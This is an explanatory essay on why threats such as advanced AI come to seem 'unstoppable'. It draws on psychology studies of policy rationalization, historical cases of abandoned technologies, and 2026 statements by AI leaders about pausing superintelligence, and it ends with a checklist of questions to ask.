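- In San Francisco, people who answered a survey just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than people who answered just before.
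- In Ontario, 248 smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law was about to ban it. Those who answered again after the law took effect remembered having smoked there less than they had first reported. Those who answered again just before it took effect gave much the same estimates as before.
- In a survey of 621 Americans, people viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the days after his inauguration in 2017 than they had in the weeks before.

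The first study compared different people, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the third followed the same people over time. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that even people who had preferred another candidate, or who disliked Trump's performance at the inauguration, became more favourable towards him. The same organisation's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the change also appeared among those who had not recently learned anything that altered their opinion of him. But Laurin measured attitudes over only a few days or weeks, and someone can feel slightly better about a president while still working to remove him.

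An outcome that is only likely can have the opposite effect. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told students that the government had decided to lower city speed limits. Some read that the change was certain, and others that it still needed a vote it would probably win. Frequent drivers liked lower limits more if the change was certain, and less if it was only likely, than students who had read about no decision. In a second experiment, 258 Americans reacted in the same two ways to a ban on using mobile phones while driving.

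These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, in which students became more accepting at 80%. The speed-limit experiment was also small, with 76 students in three groups. If the pattern is real, though, it matters a lot whether people think a threat is certain or only very likely, because even a small chance of stopping it may be enough to make them resist. Laurin and colleagues suggested this helped explain the Arab uprisings of 2011, when people saw neighbouring regimes fall and stopped thinking of their own as permanent.

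### Technologies that people gave up

Technologies in particular can look unstoppable because people remember the ones that spread. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than most people think. Abandoned technologies are easier to forget because they may leave only old files, rather than factories and users. Few people now remember, for example, that the United States carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973 to find out whether bombs could dig harbours or release natural gas.

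This kind of forgetting can make restraint look much rarer than it is. Suppose developers abandon half of all dangerous technologies, and people remember nine in ten of those that spread but only one in five of those abandoned. Abandoned technologies will then make up only about 18% of the cases people remember.

Grace lists valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics seems to have slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She also mentions vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban shows that governments can hold back something very useful for decades, though it is not an example to follow.

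People usually answer that most of these technologies were easier to give up than AI would be, because their developers had less to gain or their users had alternatives.

| Technology | What happened | Reason to continue | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed case | Weak | Other fertility treatments |
| Editing human embryos | A scientist in China did it and went to prison | Weak so far, but could grow | Screening embryos, for many inherited diseases |
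| Nuclear power | Slower growth in many countries | Strong | Coal, gas, wind and solar power |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them, and many others could build them | Strong for states that feel threatened | Protection by a nuclear ally |
| More advanced AI | Short delays so far | Very strong | Existing models, for many uses |

Grace's best reply is human embryo editing. She points out that countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to refrain. But the benefits would take a generation to appear, whereas AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans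 a year. This shows that people can neglect something valuable, but nobody had to restrain a company already investing heavily in penicillin.

The record therefore shows that people do not always build whatever they can. It contains much less evidence that they can stop a technology that is already very profitable and has no good substitute.

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

The proposals that politicians and AI companies made in 2026 rest on different beliefs about what people can still prevent. Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence assume that governments could enforce it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, which makes sense only if not building it is an option. Dario Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible" as well as "undesirable", and others expect the technology to spread whatever governments do.

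The claim that a pause is undesirable is separate from the claim that it is infeasible, but people who believe the first have a motive to believe the second. Amodei's company would also lose revenue in a long pause. Still, the lack of a verifiable agreement with China is a real obstacle.

The recent delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence against the strongest form of the claim, because they show that developers can slow down when they choose to, though a few weeks is far from a permanent halt.

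"Inevitable" can also mean that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, or that nobody can delay it by even a few years. People often use evidence for the first claim as if it proved the second. Grace thinks people worried about AI tend to make this mistake, treating a temporary delay as worthless. A five-year delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to make the systems safer.

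### What was really in the way

Leaded petrol looked indispensable in 1925 but wasn't, though by the 1950s engines and refineries had come to depend on it. The lack of a substitute for CFC refrigerants was a real obstacle, but research could remove it, as DuPont showed once it changed its position.

Addiction made it hard to ban cigarettes, but it didn't prevent governments from requiring warnings or limiting advertising. The industry's campaign of doubt made those measures seem premature. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, French commanders had real difficulty mobilising, but they also exaggerated German strength. In March 2020, Britain could no longer trace every case of Covid-19, but it could still reduce the spread.

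People can also be too confident that a threat is over. Many observers thought the Nazis were finished when they lost votes in November 1932, but Hitler no longer needed those votes to gain power. A threat can lose one source of strength and keep another, so people can't reliably judge its future from its growth or decline unless they know what it depends on.

### Questions to ask about an "unstoppable" threat

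- If everyone knew what everyone else privately thought, what would still stand in the way? Secret ballots and anonymous surveys can help to answer this.
- What would people lose if the threat stopped, and could a substitute replace it? If none exists, is anybody trying to develop one?
- Would a company or country that stopped alone fall behind, and could it check whether its rivals had stopped too?
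- Has anyone actually tried to stop this threat or a similar one? A failed attempt with strong public support is better evidence than a prediction of failure.
- Who says the threat is unstoppable, what do they gain if others believe it, and do their own actions fit the claim?
- Does "unstoppable" rule out a delay or a partial restriction, or only a complete and permanent end?
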